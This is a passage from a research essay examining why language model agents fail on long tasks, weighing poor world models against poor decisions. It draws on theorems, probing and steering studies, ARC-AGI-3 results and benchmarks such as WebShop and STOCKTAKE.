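which gives $q = 91\%$. Success then levels off at 91%, however long the task is. Real agents don't reach this happy state, because some mistakes can't be undone, like a payment to the wrong person. If one step in 2,000 causes permanent damage, success slowly falls again and reaches 50% after roughly 1,200 steps.

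Better recovery from mistakes has probably helped time horizons grow. Kwa and colleagues found that newer models were much better at adapting to their mistakes. Agents still struggled in environments that gave no clear feedback, as one would expect if recovery depends on noticing that something is wrong. A longer horizon alone doesn't show whether an agent makes fewer mistakes or repairs more of them.

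Mistakes can also come in clusters, in which case fewer tasks fail at the same step accuracy. If an agent attempts 100 tasks of 69 steps each and gets 1% of steps wrong, it makes mistakes on 69 of the 6,900 steps. If the mistakes are independent, about half of the tasks contain at least one and fail. If they come in groups of ten, because one misunderstanding spoils ten steps in a row, only about seven tasks fail.

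Steps also differ in difficulty. An agent with a 99.9% chance of getting each of 99 steps right and a 50% chance on one hard step completes the task 45% of the time, compared with 91% without the hard step. A longer task is more likely to include such a step, so success can fall with length even if the agent almost never fails a routine step. Splitting the task into shorter ones would not help with the hard step.

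### A wrong belief or a wrong choice?

Even a perfect fit to $p^n$ would leave open why the agent fails at a step. Let $b$ be the chance that it misunderstands the situation or mispredicts what an action will do, and $c$ the chance that it chooses badly when it has these things right. If either error ruins the step, then

$$p = (1-b)(1-c).$$

An agent with $b = 1\%$ and $c = 0$ has the same 99% step accuracy as one with $b = 0$ and $c = 1\%$, and both complete about half of 69-step tasks. Their success curves are identical, even though the first agent needs a better account of its world and the second needs better decision-making.

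The running-total task comes closer to separating the two, because the model has no real choice to make. It fails by looking up the wrong number, adding wrongly or losing the total, and these look like failures to keep an accurate account of the situation. Even here, a model might represent the right total internally and still write a different one. Self-conditioning is also hard to classify. The model may carry forward a wrong total from the record as a false belief, but Sinha and colleagues' score allows for that, and accuracy still fell. The remaining effect looks more like a tendency to make errors, picked up from the text, than a mistaken view of the current total.

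Zhao gave the model the correct value after step 24 and asked for steps 25 to 48 as a new task. The failure rate for each group of six steps fell to between 1.4% and 4.6%, about the level of the original short task. The correct starting point may have helped, but the new task also had shorter lists and left out the model's earlier reasoning. To measure how much the wrong state raised the failure rate, researchers would have to correct it and change nothing else.

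## Do agents fail because they lose track of the world?

If agents fail mainly because their world models are poor, then an agent should need a good world model to succeed at long tasks, and its failures should usually begin with a mistaken picture of the situation. Researchers at Google DeepMind have proved something close to the first prediction for idealised agents. The evidence on the second comes mostly from puzzles and games.

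### A proof about general agents

Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) prove in *General agents need world models* that an agent acting by habit alone, without a world model, can't be good at a wide enough range of goals over many steps.

The proof assumes a finite world with fixed rules, which the agent sees completely and in which it can get from any state to any other. A world model here is an estimate of every probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as "eventually reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between several sequences. Its depth $n$ is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence.

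The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal $\psi$ up to a certain depth, its policy $\pi$ must satisfy a regret bound, which limits how far it may fall short of the best possible policy:

$$P(\psi \mid \pi) \;\ge\; (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi'} P(\psi \mid \pi').$$

If the best possible agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time and $\delta$ is 0.25, this agent must achieve it at least 60% of the time.

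Richens and colleagues show that an observer can work out the world's probabilities just from the agent's choices between goals. Suppose a lever opens a door with probability 0.7, which the agent has learned but the observer doesn't know. The observer asks the agent to press a red or blue button and then pull the lever ten times. If the agent pressed red, it succeeds if the door opens at most $r$ times. If it pressed blue, it succeeds if the door opens more than $r$ times. The observer repeats the offer with different values of $r$ and records only which button the agent presses.

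| $r$ | Chance of at most $r$ openings | Chance of more than $r$ | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | blue |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | blue |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | red |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | red |

A perfect agent switches from blue to red at $r = 7$, so the observer can infer that the door opens about seven times in ten. With $\delta = 0.4$, the agent could also switch at 8, because a 38% chance is just over 60% of a 62% chance. That makes the estimate slightly worse. More pulls make it better, and the observer can do the same for every state and action. The error is at most

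$$\big|\hat P - P\big| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For a probability of 0.7 and $\delta = 0.1$, the estimate could be off by 0.23 at depth 10, 0.07 at depth 100 and 0.02 at depth 1,000. At depth 1,000, even an agent with only a tenth of the best possible success rate ($\delta = 0.9$) would reveal the probability to within about 0.06. The bound is much weaker for rare events. If something happens 1% of the time, the allowed error at depth 100 is about 1.5 percentage points, so a capable agent could act as if it never happened.

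Agents that look only one step ahead are exempt. An agent that must reach its goal with its very next action has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. It would press the same button whether that button worked 90% or 20% of the time, as long as the others were worse. An agent planning several steps ahead needs the probabilities themselves. Two steps that each work 80% of the time both work 64% of the time, which is better than a single step that works 50% of the time but worse than one that works 70%.

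### What the proof leaves open

Richens and colleagues tested their method on agents in a random world with 20 states and five actions, but not on a language model. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's regret bound, yet the recovered probabilities were still accurate on average. The result may therefore hold for agents less reliable than the theorem requires.

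The theorem still can't explain why a particular agent failed. It implies that an agent without an accurate world model can't do well on every such goal, so world-modelling does limit what agents can do. But an agent with an accurate world model may still plan badly, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge. The proof also shows only that someone could extract a world model from a successful agent's choices, not that the agent uses it to plan. The revised version's title, *General agents contain world models* (2025), fits this result better.

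Language model agents also break some of the theorem's assumptions, because they rarely see the whole state and usually pick their words partly at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases. For agents that choose at random, the new version requires the agent to reach more than half of the best possible success rate, and it gives a less accurate estimate. It still assumes that the agent can always return to any earlier state, which a coding agent can't do after deleting the only copy of a database.

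### Does the state fail before the action?

To find out what goes wrong first, researchers need to compare the true state with what the agent takes it to be. Song and Cai (2026), in *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, did this in three simulated environments that record the true state after every step:

- In StatefulPuzzle, the agent moves objects between rooms, containers and slots in a required order.
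- In GraphNav, it travels through rooms whose doors depend on keys and switches.
- In ToolDAG, it runs software tools that need the results of earlier tools.

The experiments varied the state size, the number of things the agent has to track, and the state dependency, the number of conditions an action depends on. At each step, one model call (the planner) read a written description of the world and picked an action. A second call updated the description using the result. A third checked the action but couldn't change anything.

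With Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, the agent solved every StatefulPuzzle task at state size 5, only some at size 10, and none at size 20 or above. A finer scan at the lowest dependency showed the drop at about size 14. In GraphNav, size and dependency affected success more equally. In ToolDAG, the agents started failing at smaller sizes.

Song and Cai compare this to water, which changes little in appearance as it warms and then suddenly boils. They argue that if independent errors were accumulating, success would decline more gradually. The results support their argument. If each tracked item went wrong equally often at every puzzle size, 99% success at size 5 would mean about 96% at size 20. Even if the larger puzzle also took four times as many moves, success would be about 85%, not zero. The error rate probably rises as the agent has more to track, although some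 large puzzles may also have needed more than the 40 steps allowed.

The sharp drop in StatefulPuzzle is weak evidence that such drops are common, because Song and Cai chose that environment partly for its drop. They ran a small pilot on several candidates and picked StatefulPuzzle for their main tests because it was the only one that met all their criteria, which included a drop of at least 20 percentage points between neighbouring levels of dependency.

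They then looked at 61 to 88 failed runs near the drop for each combination of environment and model. They counted the agent as having lost track when its description matched less than half of the true state, averaged over a few steps. The agent lost track before its first invalid action in 71% to 78% of the runs and at the same step in another 22% to 26%. The invalid action came first in at most 3%. The agent lost track a median of two steps before the invalid action.

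The order is partly a result of how the agent was built. Its planner chose actions from the written description, so any error in the description would naturally appear before the bad action it caused. An agent in an ordinary loop has the whole history in its prompt and might notice that an old note conflicts with a more recent observation. The 3% figure is more informative because it suggests that the planner seldom broke the rules when most of its description was right.

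An agent can also choose badly without breaking a rule. If it knew where everything was but spent ten steps carrying the wrong box back and forth, all ten actions would count as valid. Its description might then become less accurate during the extra steps, and the run would look like a failure of state tracking. The comparison would also leave out any run that used up its steps without an invalid action.

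The measurements are also hard to reconcile. Two steps before the first invalid action, the descriptions still matched 63% to 73% of the true state on average, but a median lead of two steps means that the match had already fallen below 50% in at least half of the runs. Both can be true only if the runs differed greatly, with some descriptions badly wrong and others nearly perfect.

Song and Cai tested the order of failure on only two models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the older GPT-4o mini. Their results don't clearly support their conclusion that stronger models can handle larger states before they fail. The drop came at about 19 for GPT-4o mini, 16 for the larger GPT-4o, 14 for the much newer Claude Haiku 4.5, and 10 for Llama-3 70B. None of these was among the strongest models of 2026, so the experiment can't show whether the strongest ones fail in the same way.

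### Reading the state inside a network

Song and Cai's agent had to write down its picture of the world, but a network may represent more than it writes. Researchers look for this with a probe, a small program trained to predict the state of the world from a network's activations, the numbers the network computes while processing text. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, then used probes to recover the positions of the pieces.

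A probe alone doesn't prove that the network uses this information. Richens and colleagues note that it can be unclear whether the world model is in the network, in the probe or in the two together. Researchers therefore also change the activations to represent a different state and check whether the network's behaviour changes to match. When Li and colleagues did this, the network's predicted moves shifted towards those legal on the altered board. So a network trained only to predict text-like sequences can learn to track a state and use it.

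A model's picture of the world may still not be coherent. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York. The models almost always proposed legal turns and could find routes between junctions. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by the models' output, it included streets that don't exist. Forcing the models to take detours made their routes much less reliable.

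Their tests check two things that a real map guarantees. If two series of turns end at the same junction with the same destination ahead, the model should allow the same continuations after both. If they end at different junctions, the model should tell them apart. A model can fail these tests and still get nearly every next turn right, because many junctions allow the same turns. The theorem exempts agents that look only one step ahead for a similar reason, since picking a good next step takes much less knowledge than planning a route.

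An agent could have the same problem without anyone noticing. In the online shop, it might represent each function correctly but represent the way they fit together inconsistently. The error would show only when an unusual order took an unfamiliar path through the code. This is a reason to take the world-modelling explanation seriously, but the taxi and Othello networks were small and trained on only one kind of data. Today's chat models are much larger, and in an agent they can also look things up.

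### Learning games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an agent can learn how an unfamiliar world works. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), this requires exploring, forming a model of that world, inferring the goal and planning. The benchmark consists of 135 small turn-based games without instructions. On each turn, the agent receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of allowed actions. It has to work out what the objects are, what the actions do and how to win. The score compares the number of actions the agent needs on each level with the number people needed when they first played it. A score of 100% means completing every level at least as efficiently as they did.

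People have solved all of the games in the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, but no leading model scored even 1% in The Decoder's list of results from the March 2026 launch. In May, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, examined 160 recordings of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* calls the most common failure "true local effect, false world model". The models detected an action's immediate effect but didn't turn it into a general rule they could use.

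In the game cd82, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to reproduce a pattern. By the sixth step, Opus 4.7 had learned that one action turned the container and another applied paint, but it never combined them to copy the pattern. In another game, it won the first level with a wrong theory of what clicking did. The second level required the correct rule, and the model never recovered.

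The world-modelling explanation only partly fits these failures. In cd82, Opus 4.7 could correctly predict the effects of both actions, but it may have lacked the goal or a plan. GPT-5.5 often considered the right theory without settling on it, while Opus 4.7 settled confidently on wrong ones. An agent also has to decide which theory to test next, and if it decides badly, it ends up with a bad world model.

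### The same models with better memory

Scores rose quickly after that. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC Prize's semi-private games. OpenAI then changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning from earlier turns and the scaffold compacted long conversations. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that with these settings the model solved all six levels of cd82, a game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official scaffold.

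ARC Prize now reports results for two scaffolds. The standard scaffold is the same for every company and carries forward only the notes the model selects. The provider adapter uses the company's own methods for preserving reasoning and shortening long conversations. The newest scores come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, and from ARC Prize.

| Model | Standard scaffold | Provider adapter |
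|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's results page doesn't label the scaffold behind Claude Fable 5.2's 97.7%, but the adapter is the likely one.

Remembering earlier work seems to matter more here than thinking harder about each move. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores for every level of reasoning effort. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even at the lowest setting, "none", but only 62.7% with the standard scaffold at the highest. The weights were the same in both cases, so the model could already learn and win these games, but it often lacked access to what it had worked out earlier.

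This is good evidence that a lack of information about the world limited these agents, but it doesn't separate the effect of a poor world model from other problems. The preserved reasoning contains plans and half-finished arguments as well as facts about the game, so preserving it may have helped the agents keep track of their plans rather than the rules. Nobody outside OpenAI can read the reasoning to check.

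ARC Prize also compared how many actions GPT-6 Astra and people needed. At the highest reasoning effort, with the adapter, the model needed fewer than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. The foundation had expected models to need far more exploration than people even when they won. If the finding is right, these agents choose well when they have a good world model. But it is partly circular, because the main sign that a model has understood a game is that it starts playing well. An agent that knew the rules but planned badly could easily look like one that hadn't understood them.

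Smaller models are still far behind. Claude Haiku 5.5, from October, scored 61.3% on the previous benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, in which each puzzle shows all its examples at once, but only 2.8% on ARC-AGI-3. It is evidently much better at finding a rule in given examples than at acting to discover one, though the results don't show whether it explores badly or learns too little from what it observes.

### Scaffolds that build the world model as a program

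Some researchers have designed scaffolds specifically for these games, and their scores aren't comparable with those in the table. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues have the model write the rules of each game as a program. The scaffold, Schema, tests the program against everything that has happened so far in the game, and the model revises the program when a prediction is wrong. The agent then uses the program to plan before it acts in the real game.

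On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% with the standard scaffold and 95.4% in Schema. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 99%, with the stronger Claude Fable 5 taking over on games that went badly. These scores are slightly inflated because Zeng and colleagues reran any game that scored below 80, using a stronger model or more reasoning, and kept the better result.

Schema makes the model state its beliefs precisely enough to be tested, and then checks them. It gives the model no information about the rules, so the large gain suggests that GPT-5.6 Sol could already discover them but didn't do so reliably without this process. Planning inside the program may also account for part of the gain, since a program can try thousands of moves without making an error.

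A simpler version of the idea works with a smaller model. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that runs a compressed version of the open-weight model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on a single graphics card without internet access. Each agent tests its theories with short series of actions and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected theories and useful scripts. The system scored 75.6 on the competition's public leaderboard. Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices, so the files explain only part of the score.

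### When the state fits in a note

Planning with a world model means predicting where different sequences of actions would lead and choosing the best one. Around the end of 2024, when OpenAI's o1 was the newest reasoning model, benchmark results suggested that language models could hardly do this, even in worlds with fairly simple states. One possible reason was that a language model has to write each predicted state into its reasoning. If so, it could plan only in worlds whose states can be described briefly, and perhaps only inefficiently.

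Results on ARC-AGI-3 have made the pessimistic part of this argument outdated, but the proposed reason still looks plausible. GPT-6 Astra did well on the benchmark's games and invented a compact notation for each one. In one game, its notes recorded the turn, the player's coordinates, whether the player was carrying anything and which way it was facing, all on one short line. In another, they listed the order in which to lengthen and shorten parts of a machine. The model did so well partly because a line like this could hold everything that mattered about the current position.

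The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, as ARC Prize points out. A short note can't fully describe a large online shop, which has thousands of files, customers who keep placing orders, and other programmers who change the code while the agent works.

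## Do agents choose badly even when they represent the situation correctly?

In METR's run with the four-step plan, Claude Opus 4.5 judged its own solution poor and then submitted it. It seems to have understood the state of its work and acted against that understanding. If this is common, better world models alone won't make agents reliable. But what a model writes about its situation may differ from what determines its actions, so Luo and colleagues looked inside the network for evaluations of actions.

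### Reading action values from a network

The study tested three open-weight models, Qwen2.5 with 7 and 32 billion parameters and GPT-OSS-20B, on two tasks. In Grid, the agent has 24 moves to reach a goal on a five-by-five grid. It sees only the four neighbouring cells, but every prompt lists all the free cells and obstacles found so far, so the agent doesn't have to remember them. The smaller Qwen model reached the goal on 13% of the maps, GPT-OSS-20B on 55% and the larger Qwen model on 58%. In WebShop, the agent has 15 steps to buy a product that matches a request and receives a reward between 0 and 1.

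The value of a move in Grid depends on how far from the goal it leaves the agent:

$$V(s,a) = -d_{M(s)}(s_a, g).$$

Here $s_a$ is the cell the move leads to, $g$ is the goal, and $d_{M(s)}$ is the length of the shortest path on the map seen so far, counting unseen cells as free. If moving up leaves the agent three steps from the goal and moving right leaves it five steps away because of a known wall, the values are −3 and −5. In WebShop, the value of clicking on a product is the average reward over 40 continuations.

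A linear probe estimates these values from the network's activations using nothing but weighted sums:

$$\hat V = Wh + b.$$

In Grid, $h$ is the list of activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. Luo and colleagues chose $W$ and $b$ so that the estimates matched the true values on 1,200 maps, then tested the probe on new maps. The WebShop probe compares two products and predicts which has the higher value. The table shows how often the model and the probe picked the better action at the same decision points.

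| Task and model | Both right | Only the model right | Only the probe right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen2.5-7B | 39.6% | 1.8% | 58.3% | 0.3% |
| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 62.2% | 0.1% | 37.5% | 0.2% |
| Grid, Qwen2.5-32B | 64.0% | 0.2% | 34.2% | 1.6% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-7B | 40.4% | 8.3% | 43.9% | 7.4% |
| WebShop, GPT-OSS-20B | 42.5% | 12.7% | 39.8% | 5.0% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-32B | 40.4% | 9.5% | 39.8% | 10.3% |

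In Grid, the model chose a worse move while the probe identified the best one at 34% to 58% of decision points. The model chose the best move while the probe missed it at most 2% of the time. In WebShop, the models picked the better of two products about half the time, roughly the rate expected by chance, while the probes were right in 80% to 84% of cases. Luo and colleagues call this gap value-policy dissociation.

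### Steering the model towards the better action

If a model evaluates actions correctly but doesn't use the result, editing its activations might improve its choices. The obvious edit, pushing the activations in the direction to which the probe assigns a higher value, had small and inconsistent effects on what the models chose.

A second method, Natural Value Transport, worked better. It starts from pairs of cases that differ in value, such as two Grid prompts that are identical except that one cell is free in the first and blocked in the second. For each pair $i$, let $\Delta v_i$ be the difference in values and $\Delta h_i$ the difference in activations. The method fits a matrix $B$ that predicts the second from the first:

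$$B = \arg\min_B \sum_i \lVert \Delta h_i - B\,\Delta v_i \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert B \rVert^2.$$

The last term keeps the weights small. To make one action look better by $\delta v$, the researchers add $B\,\delta v$ to the activations. These edits shifted the models' choices more consistently than random edits of the same size, especially in later layers.

Luo and colleagues then used the two parts together, with the probe to pick an action at each decision and the edit to push the model towards it. In WebShop, the larger Qwen model's average reward rose from 0.358 to 0.452. Reward rose less for GPT-OSS-20B (0.417 to 0.458) and the smaller Qwen model (0.473 to 0.501). In Grid, the success rate rose from 14% to 30% for the smaller Qwen model, from 58% to 64% for GPT-OSS-20B and from 59% to 68% for the larger Qwen model.

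The Grid gains are harder to interpret, because the software replaced moves into known obstacles or off the map with the legal move that the probe rated highest. They are also small given the probe's accuracy. An agent that always made the probe's top-rated move would be right about 98% of the time and should reach the goal on nearly every map, but the steered agents failed on 32% to 70% of maps. The edits therefore turned only part of the probe's information into better moves.

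### What would count as knowing an action's value?

Unlike the model, the probe was trained on the correct answers, so it may combine facts in a way that the model can't. The Grid prompt states the agent's position, the goal and every known obstacle, and a separate probe recovered at least 96% of the map's cells from the activations. GPT-OSS-20B has 2,880 activations for each token, so its probe has that many weights for each of the four moves, on a map with only 25 cells. The probe only computes weighted sums, so it can't search for a path, but with this many weights it may be able to approximate the distances on such a small map.

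The probe also worked where the agent had to take a detour, which rules out the simplest shortcut, counting rows and columns to the goal. Two further tests would help. If a probe on a network with random weights did almost as well, the network's training would explain little of the result. If the original probe still worked on much larger maps than it was trained on, the network probably does compute something like distance.

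In a weak sense, a model represents an action's value if a simple probe can read that value from its internal states. Models represent a lot by this standard. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) finds that a small probe can predict a model's expected score on a problem, in models as large as GPT-OSS-120B. In a stronger sense, the model must be able to use the value, so that changing the represented value changes its choice to match, or it can say which action is better when asked. Luo and colleagues' probes easily meet the weak standard, but the steering results only partly meet the strong one because the edits that worked weren't along the direction the probe reads.

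The models also had little opportunity to reason before acting. The prompts called for an action without an explanation, neither Qwen model has a reasoning mode, and GPT-OSS-20B ran at low reasoning effort. The dissociation may arise partly because models choose worse when they have to answer immediately.

### What reasoning changes

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, tested GPT-OSS-20B with reasoning switched on. The agent had to fetch a key and open a door on a nine-by-nine map, which it could see in full. They divided the expected loss from each move into two parts:

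$$\Delta = R + I.$$

$R$, the belief-action gap, is the value the agent loses by not taking the best action according to its own belief about the state, as read by a probe. $I$ is how much more the agent could gain if it knew the true state before choosing.

| | Total loss $\Delta$ | Belief-action gap $R$ | Value of knowing the state $I$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced to act before reasoning | 0.681 | 0.467 | 0.214 |
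| After reasoning | 0.582 | 0.268 | 0.314 |

Reasoning made the model's actions fit its decoded beliefs better, but those beliefs became less precise. On states left out of training, the probe identified the agent's exact position 35% of the time before reasoning and 13% after. Taken at face value, these results mean that after reasoning, poor knowledge of the state hurt performance slightly more than poor choices did.

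I wouldn't put much weight on that split. The prompt shows exactly where the agent is, so much of the uncertainty may come from the probe. Okcu and colleagues also had to infer the model's values from its own moves, and those values correctly predicted new moves only 29% of the time before reasoning and 45% after, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions.

Their other tests don't depend on these estimates. They interrupted the model's reasoning at many points, made it choose a move, and separately asked it about the current state. Its preferred move changed 682 times, but in only 14 of those cases did any of its six answers about the state switch between right and wrong. So the model rarely changed its move because it had corrected a fact about the state. In three failures they examined, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked the way and moved into it anyway.

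The written reasoning strongly influenced the action. When the researchers added a sentence to the model's reasoning claiming that its second choice was correct, the model always switched if it had given its first choice a probability below 70%. It still switched 62.5% of the time when that probability was at least 95%. Steering the model's activations produced the intended move only 3.6% of the time, no more often than random edits did. In a reasoning model, a good evaluation in the activations may have little effect on the action unless it also affects what the model writes.

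### Looking only one step ahead

A model can also know exactly where each action leads and still rate actions by how promising they look now. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, argue that ordinary step-by-step reasoning does this. They describe it as a greedy policy,

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \hat u(s,a),$$

where $\hat u$ is a score for the next step alone.

Their main task is to answer questions by following links in a database of facts, for example from a film to its director and then to the director's birthplace. The agent gets all the relevant links, including at least one path to the answer, so missing information can't explain its failures. A trap is a first link that scores among the best but makes the answer unreachable or much further away. Wang and colleagues compared four ways of choosing:

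- Single step follows the link with the highest score.
- Beam search keeps the eight best partial paths, still ranked by the scores of their steps.
- Lookahead simulates two steps for each link before choosing.
- FLARE, their own method, simulates 16 possible futures up to three steps deep and uses the outcomes to re-rate the first link. It then takes one step and plans again.

| Method | Fell into a trap at step 1 | Average step of first error | Recovered after an error | Correct answers on CWQ |
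|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 55.6% | 1.6 | 5.4% | 59.8% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 2.0 | 11.4% | 63.3% |
| Lookahead | 23.6% | 2.8 | 22.4% | 66.5% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 3.2 | 29.7% | 71.8% |

CWQ is one of three question sets, and the other columns combine all three. The first step mattered most. The methods did equally well when the researchers forced them to start with a correct step, and all of them failed when forced to start with a trap.

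They also prove that a greedy policy can do arbitrarily badly. Suppose the score prefers action $a$ to action $b$. One can then build a world in which $a$ leads to nothing and $b$ leads, one step later, to a reward $M$. The greedy agent gets zero however large $M$ is, while an agent that simulates one step further finds the reward. Deeper lookahead has the same weakness if the reward is just beyond its range. Over $H$ steps, an agent that looks $k$ steps ahead can lose at least

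$$R_{\max}\left\lfloor \frac{H-1}{k+1} \right\rfloor,$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward for a single step. For a task of 100 steps and a lookahead of two, that is 33 such rewards.

The proof doesn't show that language models reason greedily in this harmful sense. It allows the world to be designed after the score is fixed, and it doesn't require the score to reflect future rewards. If the score were the true action value, which includes future rewards, always taking the highest-scoring action would be optimal. A model can also write out the consequences of each option before it acts. In the experiments, the researchers imposed single-step choice on models such as Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o, which came before today's reasoning models.

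FLARE's own results in the household game ALFWorld also weaken the claim. It completed 77.8% of the tasks, while an agent trained by reinforcement learning to think before acting completed 77.4% without a search tree. Looking further ahead isn't always useful. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) compares agents that plan one tool call at a time with agents that plan the whole sequence and revise it if necessary. Neither was consistently more accurate at looking up and combining data.

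### Writing one thing and doing another

Sometimes a model works out the right action in writing and then takes a different one. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tested Gemma 2, a family of small and medium-sized Google models, in a game with several buttons that give random rewards. A player has to try unfamiliar buttons to find the best one, but loses reward with every press of a bad button. A standard method called UCB scores each button by its average reward so far plus a bonus that is larger for buttons the player has rarely pressed.

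The 27-billion-parameter model was told to calculate these scores and press the button with the highest one. It correctly worked out which button that was 87% of the time. In those cases, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried.

The model did almost as well as UCB when the software made it try every button once at the start. It could evidently choose well among buttons it had tried, and its main weakness was not trying enough of them on its own. Someone who looked only at the later steps might instead blame the model's lack of information about the buttons. Schmied and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made the smallest model try more buttons, though still too few.

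For simpler decisions, reasoning first seems to close the gap between what a model judges to be right and what it does. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) tests whether models recognise that they need a tool and whether they then use it. On tasks that all required a tool, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model recognised the need but failed to use the tool more often than it used the tool without recognising the need. The difference was 42.6 percentage points, compared with 2.0 points for the version of the model that reasons first.

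### Correct facts and wrong actions in newer models

*Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) tested 18 systems on 19,663 situations from household games, customer service, web browsing and other tasks. Seventeen pick from a list of actions without writing any reasoning, and the other is OpenAI's reasoning model GPT-6.1 Sol. For each situation, the researchers asked for the next action and, separately, for facts such as whether the last action had succeeded. The six most accurate systems had answered every factual question correctly in 73% to 85% of the cases where they chose a wrong action. GPT-6.1 Sol had the highest share.

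The percentages are misleading as evidence that decision-making is the main limit. GPT-6.1 Sol got all the facts right in 94% of situations, so most of its errors would fall there even if its choices didn't depend on whether it had the facts right. Error rates are a better comparison, and it chose wrongly 10.5% of the time when it had all the facts right and 29.9% of the time when it had at least one wrong. Also, in the three games, between 34% and 96% of the actions counted as wrong after it got the facts right were as good as the listed answer.

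The factual questions may also leave out something the decision requires. In the online shop, an agent could correctly report that its last command succeeded and that `cart.py` is open, whether or not the faulty line is still there. Li and colleagues give a test for this. Take all the situations $S$ that have the same correct answers, and let $G(s)$ be the set of correct actions in situation $s$. The facts are sufficient only if at least one action is correct in all of them:

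$$\bigcap_{s \in S} G(s) \neq \emptyset.$$

They then generated 1,200 situations, each with four rules in order of priority and a default action. The agent must apply the first rule whose condition holds, or take the default action if none does, so the facts always determine the right action. JEV, a commercial system that doesn't write out its reasoning, read nearly all the facts correctly, and it chose the right action every time when given only a list of those facts. When it had to work from the full record of events, it chose correctly 79% of the time. Adding its own earlier answers about the facts to the prompt raised this to 97%. JEV could therefore find the facts and apply the rules, but it often failed to do both in a single pass.

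GPT-6.1 Sol, the strongest model tested, was right 93% of the time when given the full record. It had all the relevant facts right in only 26 of its 86 errors, so most of its errors involved misreading the record. Weaker systems that couldn't reason in writing failed mostly because they didn't use what they had read.

### Knowing about a problem is not enough to price it

Real decisions rarely come with a list of rules. In *STOCKTAKE*, Deb and Krishnan (2026) had four models each manage the stock of an electronics importer for 26 weeks. Each model had to infer temporary problems, such as port congestion or a failing supplier, from weekly reports. Every week it placed an order and explained why, and another model checked whether the explanation named the problem.

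The researchers compared each agent's cost with two others. One was the cost of a simple rule that always orders up to the same level and ignores the signs of trouble. The other was that of a program that receives the same reports as the agent, calculates the probability of each hidden problem and simulates the results of possible orders:

$$\text{skill} = \frac{C_{\text{rule}} - C_{\text{agent}}}{C_{\text{rule}} - C_{\text{program}}}.$$

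In one run, the rule cost \$9,101, the program \$6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 \$8,539, which gives a skill of 0.26.

| Model | Hidden problems named | Average skill | Runs cheaper than the simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 42 of 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 40 of 50 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | 21 of 50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 28 of 50 |

All four models named most of the problems, usually within a week, but two of them did worse on average than the rule. Deb and Krishnan conclude that the models failed mainly in acting, not in estimating the state. Their measure of detection doesn't count false alarms, though, so a model that reported every possible problem every week would get a perfect score, and might also spend too much on protection.

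Naming a problem is also only a small part of having a good world model. In the run above, Claude Sonnet 5 recognised that the port was congested but declined to order more because 104 units were already on their way, even though the congestion was delaying them. It apparently mispredicted when the goods would arrive, which is a failure of its world model. The program used as the standard also knew the exact probability that each problem would start, continue or end, while the language models got only a general description.

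Other failures look more like bad decisions. DeepSeek-V4-Pro correctly identified a canal closure that lasted two weeks, but then ordered 80 more units and paid for air freight when customers were buying about 20 a week and 117 were already on the way. It finished that run with a skill of −1.45. GPT-5.4 tended to do too little. In 87% of the runs with a spike in freight prices, it never used the free option to lock in a rate, even though it mentioned the spikes in its explanations.

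## What changes when an agent is given the true state, a simulator or a plan?

Nobody knows whether Claude Sonnet 5 would have ordered enough in the stock-keeping test if someone had told it when the delayed goods would arrive. Giving it that information and seeing whether its order changes would test this directly.

Records of failed runs can't settle this, because wrong beliefs and bad choices cause each other. An oracle intervention breaks this circle. Researchers hand the agent perfect information of one kind, change nothing else, and measure how much its success rate $J$ rises:

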